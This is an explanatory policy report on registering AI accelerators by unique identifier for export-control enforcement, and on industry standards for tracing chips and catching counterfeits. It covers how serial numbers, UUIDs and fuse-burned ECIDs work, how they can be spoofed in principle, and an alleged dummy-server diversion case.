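# Unique chip identities and serial-number registries for AI accelerators

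## Why anyone would register AI chips one by one

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models run on. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia designs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk put the price of common Nvidia models at $10,000 to $40,000 each, and companies that train the largest models link thousands of accelerators together. A registry of accelerators would have one entry per chip, linking its unique identifier to facts such as its owner, location and condition. The Asterisk essay describes a simple version that would list an owner for each of the unique numbers manufacturers already put on advanced chips, and would be updated whenever a chip changes hands, breaks or goes out of use. Governments run similar registries for cars, but as of December 2026 there is no comprehensive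 public one for accelerators.

Most of the pressure for a chip registry comes from export controls, which require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods abroad or to certain buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US rules, which have restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a user or place that its export authorisation does not allow. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides the smuggling route into initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, port exit and transshipment (sending goods on through another country). Smugglers often buy the chips through a shell company in a country that faces no restrictions. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification”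 Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

Nobody knows how many advanced chips have been smuggled into China. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites one estimate of over 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise is cautious about such figures because the statistical models behind them build on a little over ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed. The true total is double the detected one if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and ten times as large if nine-tenths does.

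Recent rules make it harder to enforce export controls using only the total numbers of chips shipped and found. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200, and of comparable and weaker chips, to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Once BIS grants some of those licences, an H200 in Shenzhen may be lawful or smuggled, and only the history of that individual chip can show which.

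Counting chips also fails to detect substitution. Suppose a data centre receives 1,000 chips under a licence and its operator sells 200 of them. Before an inspection, the operator can borrow 200 identical chips from a neighbour, so the total is still 1,000. An inspector who has a list of the 1,000 original identifiers, and can read identifiers reliably off the chips, would find 200 that are not on the list.

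### From the foundry to the data centre

The firms that handle each chip already hold parts of the information a registry would need. To make a GPU, for example, Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms). TSMC builds the circuits on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. Accelerator dies (the bare pieces of silicon) are so large that only a few dozen fit on a wafer. TSMC tracks its wafers in numbered lots, so it knows how many it made, when, and for which customer. It has no commercial reason to learn who will use the chips.

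The foundry does have a legal reason to know who designed the chips it makes. Under a BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026, foundries need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same condition applies to the packaging and test plant that handles the chip next, which may be run by TSMC itself or by a specialist contractor. The plant cuts up the wafer, mounts the good dies on a base beside stacks of fast memory, and tests the result. This is the first point at which finished accelerators can be counted. The plant's records link each one to the wafer it came from and show how many dies failed. The number of failures matters because a chip written off as scrap and then sold would never appear in anyone's sales records.

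Nvidia, the chip vendor, owns the finished part, has its serial number and knows the first buyer. That buyer is often a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which typically builds eight accelerators into one machine. The server maker's assembly record links the accelerators' serial numbers to the server's, and its sales record lists the customer and the delivery address.

Distributors and resellers come next. They trade in whole servers, often still in their crates, and have no need to open them. Their invoices, like customs declarations, may list only model, quantity and value. Feldgoise points out that each of these sales is another opportunity for smuggling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, rates customs data analysis as usable today for spotting countries used as transit points. However, such data show flows of goods and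 cannot identify individual chips.

At the end of the supply chain, the data-centre operator enters the servers in its own inventory and, once they are running, can read each chip's identity through management software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that servers often sit in their boxes at data centres for weeks or months, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. During that time they have no power and cannot be queried remotely. Even once a server is running, its operator is often not its user, because most AI development takes place on rented chips.

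Huang has said that Nvidia chips reached China “somewhere down the road, from our customers’ customers’ customer”, through a supply chain too complicated to track. He has an obvious interest in that view, but it has some merit. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to track sensitive production runs by sending employees to watch the chips from the factory to the destination and account for every sealed crate, which was costly and open to abuse.

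Contrary to Huang's claim, Nvidia has looked past its first customer when it wanted to. It investigated shipments to Megaspeed, a company it suspects of possible smuggling, until, by Huang's account, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. So getting access to other firms' records and premises is harder than keeping records. Serial numbers allow tracing after the fact, as with one server rack in Shanghai, but only if each firm along the way answers inquiries.

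### Policing exports now, counting compute later

A registry would give export investigators a starting point when a chip turns up where it should not be, because the last holder on record would have to explain how it left. BIS now relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on end users abroad. These methods do catch smugglers, but they do not track the chips themselves. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know “where these chips will end up after the initial export”. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) proposes that chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a ledger, which auditors could use to detect diversion and assign liability for it.

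Shell companies are the weak spot in this scheme because liability doesn't deter a firm with no assets or staff. Whoever sold to that firm would therefore need to bear some of the risk. Even when a shell company is involved, the ledger shows investigators at which sale they lost track of the chips.

The other proposed use, verifying international agreements on AI, is more distant. If states agreed to limit or disclose their AI development, each would want to know how much computing power the others had. Sastry and colleagues argue that a registry could supply precise figures because so few companies make the chips, and that agreements become more feasible the better states can show that they comply. They also cite the Cold War "missile gap", when wrong estimates of Soviet missiles led the United States to build more of its own. Ansari compares a registry that follows chips from fabrication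 to destruction with nuclear material accountancy, the record-keeping that inspectors use to check that uranium and plutonium are still where a state declared them.

These uses call for different registries. BIS needs entries for chips that leave American control, and only BIS and its partners need to read them. A treaty registry would also have to cover the chips inside the United States and give rivals some form of access. A missing entry means one lost lead for export enforcement, but it could defeat the purpose of a treaty, since a state that wanted to cheat would use the chips it had left out.

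### Why the factory is the place to start

Registering every unit of most goods at manufacture would mean enrolling thousands of factories, but the Asterisk essay counted fewer than two dozen plants in the world able to make advanced AI chips. Production is even more concentrated than that count suggests. Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips (10 nanometres and below) at about 90 percent in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. TSMC's leading processes in turn depend on lithography machines built by one company, ASML in the Netherlands.

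The same paper compares an unregistered accelerator to a "ghost gun", a home-made firearm without a serial number. A person can make a gun in a workshop, but secretly building a chip factory anywhere near the state of the art is far harder. The remaining risk is that a known factory reports fewer chips than it makes. Sastry and colleagues think this unlikely, and suggest that inspectors could put instruments on the production equipment or look for undeclared purchases of materials.

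Registering chips at the factory would not cover accelerators already in use, which someone would have to register by other means. It also depends on the government of the country where the factory is. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes accelerators for Huawei, and no American rule can oblige it to register them. This hardly matters for export enforcement, because the chips BIS wants to track come mainly from TSMC, but a treaty registry without Chinese production would count only one side's chips. Ansari adds that the concentration of manufacturing that all of this depends on is eroding, and that some of the proposed hardware is years from ready.

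### Which chip, where, and computing what

Debates about "tracking" chips often confuse three questions: which chip this is, where it is, and what it is computing. Each question needs different tools, and some of these tools are much closer to ready than others.

A registry identifies individual chips by listing the genuine identifiers and allowing each to appear only once, so if two owners claim the same chip, something is wrong. Because anyone can copy a number, the registry alone cannot show that a physical chip is the one in the entry, and someone has to check the hardware. Ansari rates chip registries as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no new science.

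A registry stores only claims about where chips are. An entry that puts a chip in a data centre in Johor records that somebody reported it there on some date. Checking the claim requires a visit or a measurement. In the most studied method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds comes from at most 1,500 kilometres away. The server also needs to know which chip replied, because otherwise a smuggler could keep one chip near the server to answer for a hundred others. This is one reason why *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends pairing such timing with a central registry. CSET compared five ways of locating chips and found only physical inspection and this kind of timing good enough. Companies' own inventory software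 was not secure enough, and a registry that merely copies from it may have the same weakness.

A registry entry does not show what a chip is computing. Sastry and colleagues point out that even the chip itself handles only very low-level instructions, from which it is hard to tell what the work is for. Ansari rates tools that would measure the work directly, such as tamper-resistant counters on the chip, as still at the research stage. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

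The November 2026 rule shows why this gap matters. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop firms from getting round the controls by renting computing power in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre anywhere needs a licence to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A registry could show that a data centre in Thailand holds 5,000 H100s, but whether it needs a licence depends on who rents them, and an operator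 can cross the threshold by changing customers without moving any chips.

### What exists in December 2026

On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the government had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. “We do not even know who is importing these chips,” he said, The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. His officials want the names so that they can create registry records and watch for equipment being re-exported. Malaysia is one of five countries for which the November rule added licence requirements because of the risk of diversion, and its customs service has neither the buyers' names nor the chips' identifiers.

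Companies hold whatever records exist. Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool, which it will now require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use, covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to The Standard's *Nvidia to deploy tracking tech, appoint security executives to tighten chip oversight*. The November rule requires exporters to report certain shipments to American-owned buyers in the five countries, and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS also expects them to keep records of how a foreign data centre vets its customers. Congress is still considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported AI chips. This would help establish where a chip is, but would not settle who, if anyone, keeps the full list.

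## Printed serial numbers and identifiers burned into silicon

An Nvidia data-centre GPU has several numbers that a registry could use to identify it. One is printed on a label, software can read several others, and chipmakers commonly burn another into the silicon. The usefulness of each depends on four properties. An identifier is unique if no two devices share it, and permanent if nobody can change it, remove it or move it to another device. It is readable if an inspector can get the value with the access and tools they have, and authentic if the inspector can tell that the value came from the device in front of them and not from a sticker, a saved file or another machine.

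An identifier can have some of these properties without the others. A car's number plate, for example, is unique and readable from across the street, but anyone with a screwdriver can move it to another car. The number stamped into the frame is much harder to change, but also harder to find.

### The numbers on a GPU

Data-centre staff can read a GPU's identifying numbers with nvidia-smi, a command-line program that works through the GPU's driver (the software that lets an operating system control the chip). In the program's manual, Nvidia defines the serial number as the one "physically printed on each board", meaning the circuit board that the GPU sits on. The same number therefore exists in both printed and electronic form.

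Nvidia calls this serial number globally unique and immutable, but only the electronic copy can be immutable, since anyone holding the board can peel off a label or print a new one. The number is unique to the board, and Nvidia notes elsewhere in the manual that several GPUs on one board may share it. Nvidia recommends other identifiers to administrators who need consistency.

Each Nvidia GPU has a universally unique identifier (UUID), which Nvidia describes as immutable but which no label shows. If a customs officer photographs the serial number on a seized board and a cloud company's logs list its GPUs by UUID, matching the two requires a table that pairs serial numbers with UUIDs. The company can easily make this table because nvidia-smi reports both numbers. A registry would need one too, preferably from the manufacturer rather than from the company it is meant to check.

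Nvidia also gives each GPU a per-device identifier (PDI), a 64-bit number that it says is guaranteed to be unique. In its definition, Nvidia does not explain how it composes the number or how the PDI relates to the UUID.

The chassis serial number identifies the enclosure around the GPU. On systems that supply it, nvidia-smi reports it along with a slot number and a tray index, which give the GPU's position inside the enclosure. A GPU moved to another machine should show a new chassis number, so the number can't serve as the GPU's own identifier, but it is a useful cross-check. If a registry has paired a GPU with one chassis and the GPU turns up in another, somebody has repaired the machine or taken it apart.

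Several other fields look like chip identifiers, but an inventory based on any of them would start to become inaccurate at the first repair. The index (GPU 0, GPU 1 and so on) can change when the machine restarts. The PCI bus ID gives the GPU's position on the server's internal connections, so it can change when someone adds or moves a card. The driver assigns the board ID. A part number identifies a model, so every GPU of that model has the same one. An administrator can give a GPU a hostname of up to 64 characters.

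In its definitions, Nvidia doesn't say where each number is stored. The electronic serial number is probably in the InfoROM, a small memory on the board that Nvidia describes as persistent storage for configuration and state data. The UUID and PDI probably come from the chip itself.

The tool's manual lists commands that let an administrator change settings such as the GPU's power limit and its division into smaller instances, but none that rewrites a serial number, UUID or PDI. There may still be an undocumented way to change at least the serial number. Nvidia refers to the InfoROM version "flashed" on the board, which suggests that someone with the right software can write to that memory again.

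Reading the electronic numbers requires a working machine with power. Nvidia's guide to finding serial numbers (2023) describes a method that doesn't need the driver. It uses Redfish, a standard interface to the small management computer inside a server. Nvidia called the feature relatively new and told customers to ask their hardware vendor whether their servers supported it. Neither method works for the servers that, as Huang told the Senate, sit in their boxes for weeks or months. For those, an inspector has only the printed labels. Unless the inspector opens the machine, these are the labels on the server and its box, which identify the server but not the GPUs inside.

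### A number made of broken fuses

The electronic chip ID (ECID) identifies the die itself. The manufacturer writes it into a row of one-time fuses, microscopic links that each store one bit. An intact link might represent 0 and a blown one 1. Test equipment writes the number by sending enough current through selected links to blow them. Software can read the pattern afterwards but cannot restore a blown link, because the chip has no means of rebuilding it. In a memory such as the InfoROM, by contrast, a new value can overwrite the old one.

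Cankaya writes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that the identifier is burned into the die at wafer test, while the die is still at the foundry and before packaging. The number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer within that lot, and the die's position on the wafer. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number with the same contents, which the company programs when it first tests the device. According to IEEE-USA InSight, a maker can also include in the number the speed and temperature at which the chip qualified.

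The 2013 edition of the IEEE 1149.1 standard introduced a common way to read a chip's unique number. The standard covers the test access port, four or five pins through which engineers can test a chip that is already soldered to a board. Earlier editions had an instruction called IDCODE for reading the manufacturer, part number and version, which are the same for every chip of one type. IEEE (2013) added an instruction called ECIDCODE for reading a value "used to identify and track individual integrated circuits". This instruction is optional, so an accelerator can meet the standard without offering a readable unique number.

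U-Boot, an open-source program that starts up small computers, includes a file under Nvidia's copyright for the company's Tegra chips, which went into tablets and similar devices. A comment in the file gives the complete layout of the chip's 64-bit identifier. A Linux driver for the fuses, in a copy hosted by OpenBMC, marks the same fields as applying to "Tegra30 and later", so more than one model used this layout. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs may use a different one.

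An imaginary accelerator that follows the Tegra layout comes from wafer 14 of lot A1B2C, where its die sat in column 4, row 6. Its codes for chip type, vendor and factory are also made up.

| Field | Bits | Value | In binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | 4 | 5 | 0101 |
| Vendor | 4 | 1 | 0001 |
| Factory | 6 | 3 | 000011 |
| Lot | 26 | A1B2C | 01000000010011100001000100 |
| Wafer | 6 | 14 | 001110 |
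| Column (X) | 9 | 4 | 000000100 |
| Row (Y) | 9 | 6 | 000000110 |

The lot code needs a conversion, because it has five characters that can each be a digit or a letter. Counting A as 10, B as 11 and so on up to Z as 35 makes it a number in base 36:

10 × 36⁴ + 1 × 36³ + 11 × 36² + 2 × 36 + 12 = 16,857,156

Five such characters allow 60,466,176 different lots, which just fit into 26 bits. The seven fields joined end to end make 64 bits, or 510D013844380806 in hexadecimal.

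No two dies come from the same spot on the same wafer, so the number is unique as long as the factory never reuses a lot code. Another manufacturer with a different layout could produce the same 64 bits by chance, so a registry should store the manufacturer's name with the number. The number also links the chip to the foundry's production records. Cankaya infers that TSMC keeps a full list of the ECIDs it has burned, which could serve as a master record of existing chips.

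An attacker can alter an ECID by blowing more fuses, which turns 0s into 1s. Cankaya argues that this could corrupt the ECID but not set it to a value of the attacker's choosing, which is nearly right. In the example above, however, blowing one more fuse changes row 6 (binary 110) to row 7 (binary 111), so the ECID ends in 807 instead of 806 and matches that of the neighbouring die. The change would show up in a registry if the neighbouring die had its own entry, or if it had failed its tests and never become a product. The chip's designer can prevent this by storing each bit as a pair of fuses with exactly one blown, because blowing any more would leave a pair with both blown, which is invalid. Designers can also lock the fuses against further writing before the chip leaves the factory.

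Changing a burned-in identifier to an arbitrary value requires a laboratory. The attacker would have to strip the chip's packaging, rebuild links with a focused ion beam, an instrument that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, and then repackage the chip. Cankaya expects that analysts could find traces of this afterwards, although he found no published work demonstrating the chemical part of that detection for tampering. Altering one chip this way may be possible, but altering thousands would be slow and would probably destroy some of them.

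An inspector can read the ECID through the test port without opening or damaging the chip package, by connecting a standard adapter to the pins on the board. In a working data centre, this means taking a server out of service and opening it. The inspector also needs the manufacturer's documentation to interpret the result.

| Identifier | Unique | Permanent | Readable | Authentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
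| Printed board label | One per board | No | By eye, with the server open | No |
| Electronic serial number | One per board | According to Nvidia | With power, through the driver or management interface | No |
| UUID | One per GPU | According to Nvidia | With power, through the driver | No |
| PDI | One per GPU | Not stated | With power, through the driver | No |
| Chassis serial number | One per chassis | Changes when the GPU moves | With power, through the driver, on some systems | No |
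| ECID | One per die | Yes, short of laboratory work | Through test pins, or software if the maker provides it | No |

### Labels without servers

A criminal case in New York shows what can happen when inspectors rely on labels. In March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of a co-founder of an American server maker, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they conspired to send servers containing restricted GPUs to China without a licence. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly placed the orders and claimed to be the final customer. It bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

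The department does not name the server maker, but Fortune (2026) identifies it as Supermicro. *Deception, ‘dummy servers’ enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the company has acknowledged its association with all three men.

The Southeast Asian company had to show that it still held the servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas in place of the real machines to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff during an August 2025 audit. Some of the replicas were allegedly used again for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before the inspection, according to the department, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate removing serial-number stickers and attaching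 them to the replicas and their boxes. The department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it worked.

These are allegations, and the three men are presumed innocent unless a court finds them guilty. As of 20 March 2026, the authorities had arrested two of them, and the third was a fugitive. Each faces three conspiracy counts, the most serious of which carries up to 20 years in prison.

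If prosecutors are right, the replicas could have passed quite a careful check of the paperwork. An inspector who counted boxes would have found the expected number. If the stickers had come from the real servers, an inspector who compared the serial numbers with the invoices would have found that they all matched. A registry based on those stickers would have listed thousands of servers in a warehouse that held none.

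Switching on a replica would have exposed it, and opening it to look for the GPUs might have too, depending on how much effort had gone into the inside. Either check takes longer than reading a sticker, but when nearly all the machines are fakes, an inspector needs to check only a few. It is harder to find a few dozen fakes in a warehouse where most of the servers are real.

### Anyone who can read a number can copy it

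Electronic identifiers make this fraud harder, because a replica with no GPU has no identifier to report. But they do not prevent it, because a computer's owner can make it report any number.

Suppose an operator in Malaysia has to send a registry a monthly list of the GPUs in its data centre. It runs nvidia-smi once, while all of the GPUs are present, and saves the output to a file. It then sells half of the GPUs and resends the file each month with a new date. The serial numbers and UUIDs are genuine and match the registry.

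A live connection to the servers is only somewhat better. The registry's query goes through the driver and the operating system, both of which the operator controls and could modify to return the saved numbers. Burning the identifier permanently into fuses does not prevent this, because a remote registry receives only the number that software reports. In the Tegra code, software reads the separate fuse fields, assembles the 64-bit number and passes it on. Changing one line of that code would make it pass on a different number without altering any fuses.

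Requiring each identifier to appear only once in the registry does not catch a copied identifier, because the buyer of a smuggled GPU has no reason to report anything to an American or international registry. The registry therefore receives only the false report.

An inspector who visits in person and reads the ECID with their own adapter is in a much stronger position, because the reading doesn't pass through the operator's software. But the chip returns the same value every time, so a cheap microcontroller wired to the test pins could return it too. Although this would be a lot of trouble for one chip, the weakness is the same as with the saved file.

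A forger may not need to read a chip's number to fake it. A lot usually contains 25 wafers, each holding a few dozen accelerator dies, so someone who knows the layout and has one genuine ECID can work out the likely numbers of around a thousand others from the same lot. A registry that lists only finished chips would reject some of these guesses, because some of the dies will have failed their tests. Makers could prevent guessing by using long random numbers, but anyone who has read one can still repeat it.

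A longer or more deeply burned-in serial number still does not prove a chip's identity. To prove it, the chip has to compute a response to a new challenge each time, using a secret key that never leaves the silicon.

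## How the chip industry already traces parts and catches counterfeits

Chipmakers and their customers had reasons to track individual parts long before anyone proposed an AI chip registry. Carmakers want to find every vehicle with a chip from a faulty batch, and armed forces want to avoid counterfeits. Traceability is the documented path of a part from its manufacture to its current holder, and authentication is evidence that the part is what its seller claims.

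A part can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Nitza Basoco of Teradyne, which makes chip-testing equipment, gave an example in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*. Customers of her previous employer returned some faulty devices, and the company eventually worked out that the devices had failed its tests and that somebody had then taken and sold them. They were genuine, but they hadn't reached the customers legitimately. Somebody can also replace a part that has good paperwork with a fake. The replica servers in the New York case allegedly had serial-number stickers from real machines, so their paper trail would have looked complete.

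A smuggled H200 resembles Basoco's devices. It is a real Nvidia product that would pass any test of authenticity, and the only problem is how it reached its current location. Anti-counterfeiting tools can detect dummy servers, but they cannot show that a working server is in the wrong country.

The World Semiconductor Council's *WSC Anti Counterfeiting White Paper* (2014) describes most counterfeit chips as real components, often taken from electronic waste, that someone has re-marked to look newer or better. A smuggler could do the reverse and label a restricted accelerator as an older, unrestricted model. Tracing a chip's ECID to its production records would expose either trick, because the records show which product the die was.

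### Following a die through the factory

After a foundry finishes a wafer, a machine called a prober tests each die by touching it with fine needles. The results go into a wafer map, a grid of codes that mark each die as, for example, "good", "good at a lower speed" or "failed". The chip-manufacturing association SEMI sets a standard for these maps in its *Specification for Substrate Mapping* (2005), usually called E142. It defines the data that factories need to report, store and transmit for wafers and for the frames, strips and trays that carry parts through packaging. It also sets a common file format so that one company's machines can read another's maps.

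Critical Manufacturing's *Substrate Map*, a factory software manual, lists several kinds of E142 map, including maps of test codes, device identifiers and transfers. The company's example wafer has 520 dies on a grid of 27 by 26 positions, and separate identifiers for the wafer and its lot.

Factories can trace chips by recording each transfer during packaging. Suppose a packaging machine picks up the die at column 4, row 6 of a wafer and puts it in the second position of a tray. The factory records both positions. When another machine later prints a code on the finished package, the factory records which tray position that package came from. Anyone with all the records can then trace the printed code back to the die's position on the wafer. Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions, which sells software for this, told Semiconductor Engineering that the standard involves "simply x, y location on the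 wafer, placement on the package", and a record of both.

A 2020 revision extended the tracing to raw materials and some process conditions, according to Sun's *Standard for Substrate Mapping Recently Updated*. If a batch of solder turns out to be bad, the packaging firm can find the devices that contain it.

Anyone matching these maps to ECIDs may have to convert the coordinates. The coordinates in wafer-test data depend on the prober and its settings, and Sun (2026) writes in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* that they probably differ from E142's. Suppose a prober counts columns from 1 and the packaging plant's map counts from 0. A die with column 4 burned into its fuses would be in column 3 on the map. A registry that joined the two records without converting the coordinates would attach the package to the neighbouring die. SEMI's task force has proposed a standard way to convert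 between the systems and planned to ballot it in August and September 2026.

Packaging firms have been slow to adopt E142 because their profit margins are thin. Huntley, who has a product to sell, called the delay shocking and said that some firms are now losing business because they do not comply. Packages with no machine-readable code require manual work. Custodio, dela Fuente and Abug (2025), in *DTT*, describe a plant in the Philippines where operators had to key in every such device at final test, which was practical only for small volumes.

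### One identifier from the factory to the finished system

E142 covers what happens inside factories. SEMI's *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (2019), known as T23, extends traceability to the point where the device goes into a finished system. It sets minimum requirements for a traceable ID that suppliers and board makers can use to refer to a particular device. The ID can be an ECID or a two-dimensional code on the package, and the device can be a single chip or a stack of several.

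Companies that buy chips and build systems wanted the standard so that they could cite it in purchase orders. As Huntley describes it, the supplier would mark each device with a unique ID. On delivery, the customer would reject any device whose ID was unreadable or did not match the shipping information. Each company would then demand the same from its own suppliers.

Huntley writes that the ID should not identify the product, the lot or the number of devices shipped, because competitors and hackers could use that information. An ECID in the Tegra layout, however, contains the chip's lot, wafer and position on the wafer. A competitor who collected enough ECIDs might estimate how many wafers the company had ordered, much as Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from serial numbers. A registry could avoid this by keeping the ECID private and giving each chip a random public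 number.

Companies share anything beyond the ID only under contracts and confidentiality agreements. Huntley's example is a module containing several chips, and the same process applies to an accelerator with its memory stacks. If the module fails, the designer sends its ID to the packaging firm, which returns a manufacturing report and the IDs of the parts inside. The designer then sends those IDs to the foundry and the other suppliers. Each sends its report directly to the designer, because the packaging firm may not know what the dies do and the designer may want to keep it that way. The designer ends up with the whole history, but a customs officer with the same ID and no contract would not receive any of these reports.

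T23 does not prove that an ID is genuine, but an earlier set of SEMI standards, T20, first published in 2008, provides a way to check. Under T20, an authentication organisation issues unpredictable codes for products, and anyone in the supply chain can ask whether a code is valid. Circuits Assembly's *New SEMI Standards Counter Fake Chips* describes buyers using a free service to check a batch's encrypted number before paying. A counterfeiter can still copy a valid code from a real package, though the service might detect this if it receives repeated queries about the same code from several countries.

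SEMI states that T20 does not cover traceability, although it could be extended to do so. The group behind T23 has also worked on the problem, proposing a standard on counterfeit prevention. The proposal's entry dates from April 2019, and SEMI's *Traceability NA TC Chapter Meeting Minutes* (2025) still listed it almost six years later.

### Counterfeits in military equipment

The US government became involved because of its own purchases. In November 2011 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Carl Levin and John McCain, announced that an inquiry had found more than 1,800 incidents of suspected counterfeit electronics in the defence supply chain, involving over a million parts. ABC News' *Senate Homes in on China's Role in Counterfeit Parts* (2011) reports that McCain asked how many had gone uncaught if a million had been caught. Estimates of chip smuggling also have to account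 for undetected cases.

The committee published its full report in May 2012. Its press release (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012) listed suspect parts in the Air Force's largest cargo plane, in assemblies for special-operations helicopters and in a Navy surveillance aircraft. Tracing the parts was laborious. According to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012), the inquiry covered transactions in 2009 and 2010. The committee followed 100 of the 1,800 cases back through the supply chain and traced 70 percent of the suspect parts in those cases to China.

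Companies often knew about counterfeit parts but did not report them. Most of the cases apparently never reached the Defense Department or the police, according to IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry*. Boeing did not report a suspect part in the Navy aircraft until the committee began asking about it. L-3 Communications told the Air Force about a suspect memory chip the day before the committee's staff were due to meet the officials running the programme. An accelerator registry that relied on companies to report missing chips would face the same reluctance, particularly from a company that might lose its export licence.

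Congress acted before the final report came out. A law that President Obama signed in December 2011 required the Defense Department (DoD) to develop practices for tracing and testing parts, according to Nextgov's *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012). DoD implemented the requirement through two clauses in its procurement regulations, the DFARS.

Clause 252.246-7007, from 2014, requires larger contractors to run a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeit electronic parts. They must also report suspect parts, including to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a shared database of warnings about defective and counterfeit products. GIDEP helps identify bad batches and dishonest brokers, but it lists only problem parts, and a registry would need to list good ones too.

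Clause 252.246-7008, which followed in 2016, controls where contractors buy. The National Law Review describes it as a hierarchy with three tiers:

1. If a part is in production or an approved source has it in stock, the contractor must buy from the original manufacturer, an authorised supplier, or a supplier that obtains its parts only from those.
2. If the part is out of production and no approved source has stock, the contractor may use a supplier that it has approved itself.
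3. If neither route works, the contractor may buy elsewhere but has to notify the government and take responsibility for inspecting and testing the part.

For the second tier, DoD expects contractors to choose suppliers using established industry standards, and it can audit their choices. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes two of the best known. AS5553 covers purchasing practices for avoiding counterfeits, and AS6171 covers laboratory tests for detecting them.

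The second clause also covers contractors that neither made a part nor are authorised suppliers of it. They must be able to trace the part back to the original manufacturer or, if they can't, have it tested and authenticated. Testing costs money, so contractors have a reason to ask for a part's history before they buy it. Tests can replace that history only because DoD mainly wants parts that work, and no laboratory test can show that an accelerator left Taiwan legally.

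Resellers are a weak point even in this strict system. When it proposed the clause in 2015, DoD noted that an "authorized reseller" does not have to obtain its parts from the original manufacturer. The clause therefore defines an authorized supplier as one that has a contract with, or written authority from, the manufacturer.

DoD agencies have also tried attaching an identity to parts that lack one. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the armed forces, used marks containing DNA that a laboratory can recognise. DARPA, the department's research agency, funded a programme called SHIELD to develop a dielet, a tiny separate chip that would sit on a part's package and answer a reading device's cryptographic challenge. Neither became a standard feature of commercial chips. Both can authenticate a part only from the moment somebody attaches them, so if a distributor marks a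 counterfeit by mistake, the fake carries a genuine mark. A dielet would add little to an accelerator, whose own die is large enough to hold a secret key that cannot come off with the packaging.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, opposes government-mandated marking techniques adopted without industry input. It would rather have agencies buy from manufacturers and their authorised channels than from whoever offers the lowest acceptable price.

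### The argument over a central database

NIST, the American standards agency, has made a new attempt at industry-wide tracing. At a workshop in April 2025, chip and design-software companies chose traceability as their top goal for both the following year and 2028–2029. NIST held a second workshop in January 2026 and this time invited companies that buy chips, including Google, Microsoft and Volkswagen.

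*Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed the problem is too large for any one company, but few wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one. Participants were willing to agree on shared terms and interfaces but not to expose proprietary data, and they could not settle who should pay. The cloud companies' group aimed to agree on a minimum set of data within about six months and test it within a year, with an estimate of the added cost. In May 2026 NIST was about to start on a prototype and had not decided whether it would cover the whole system or one segment.

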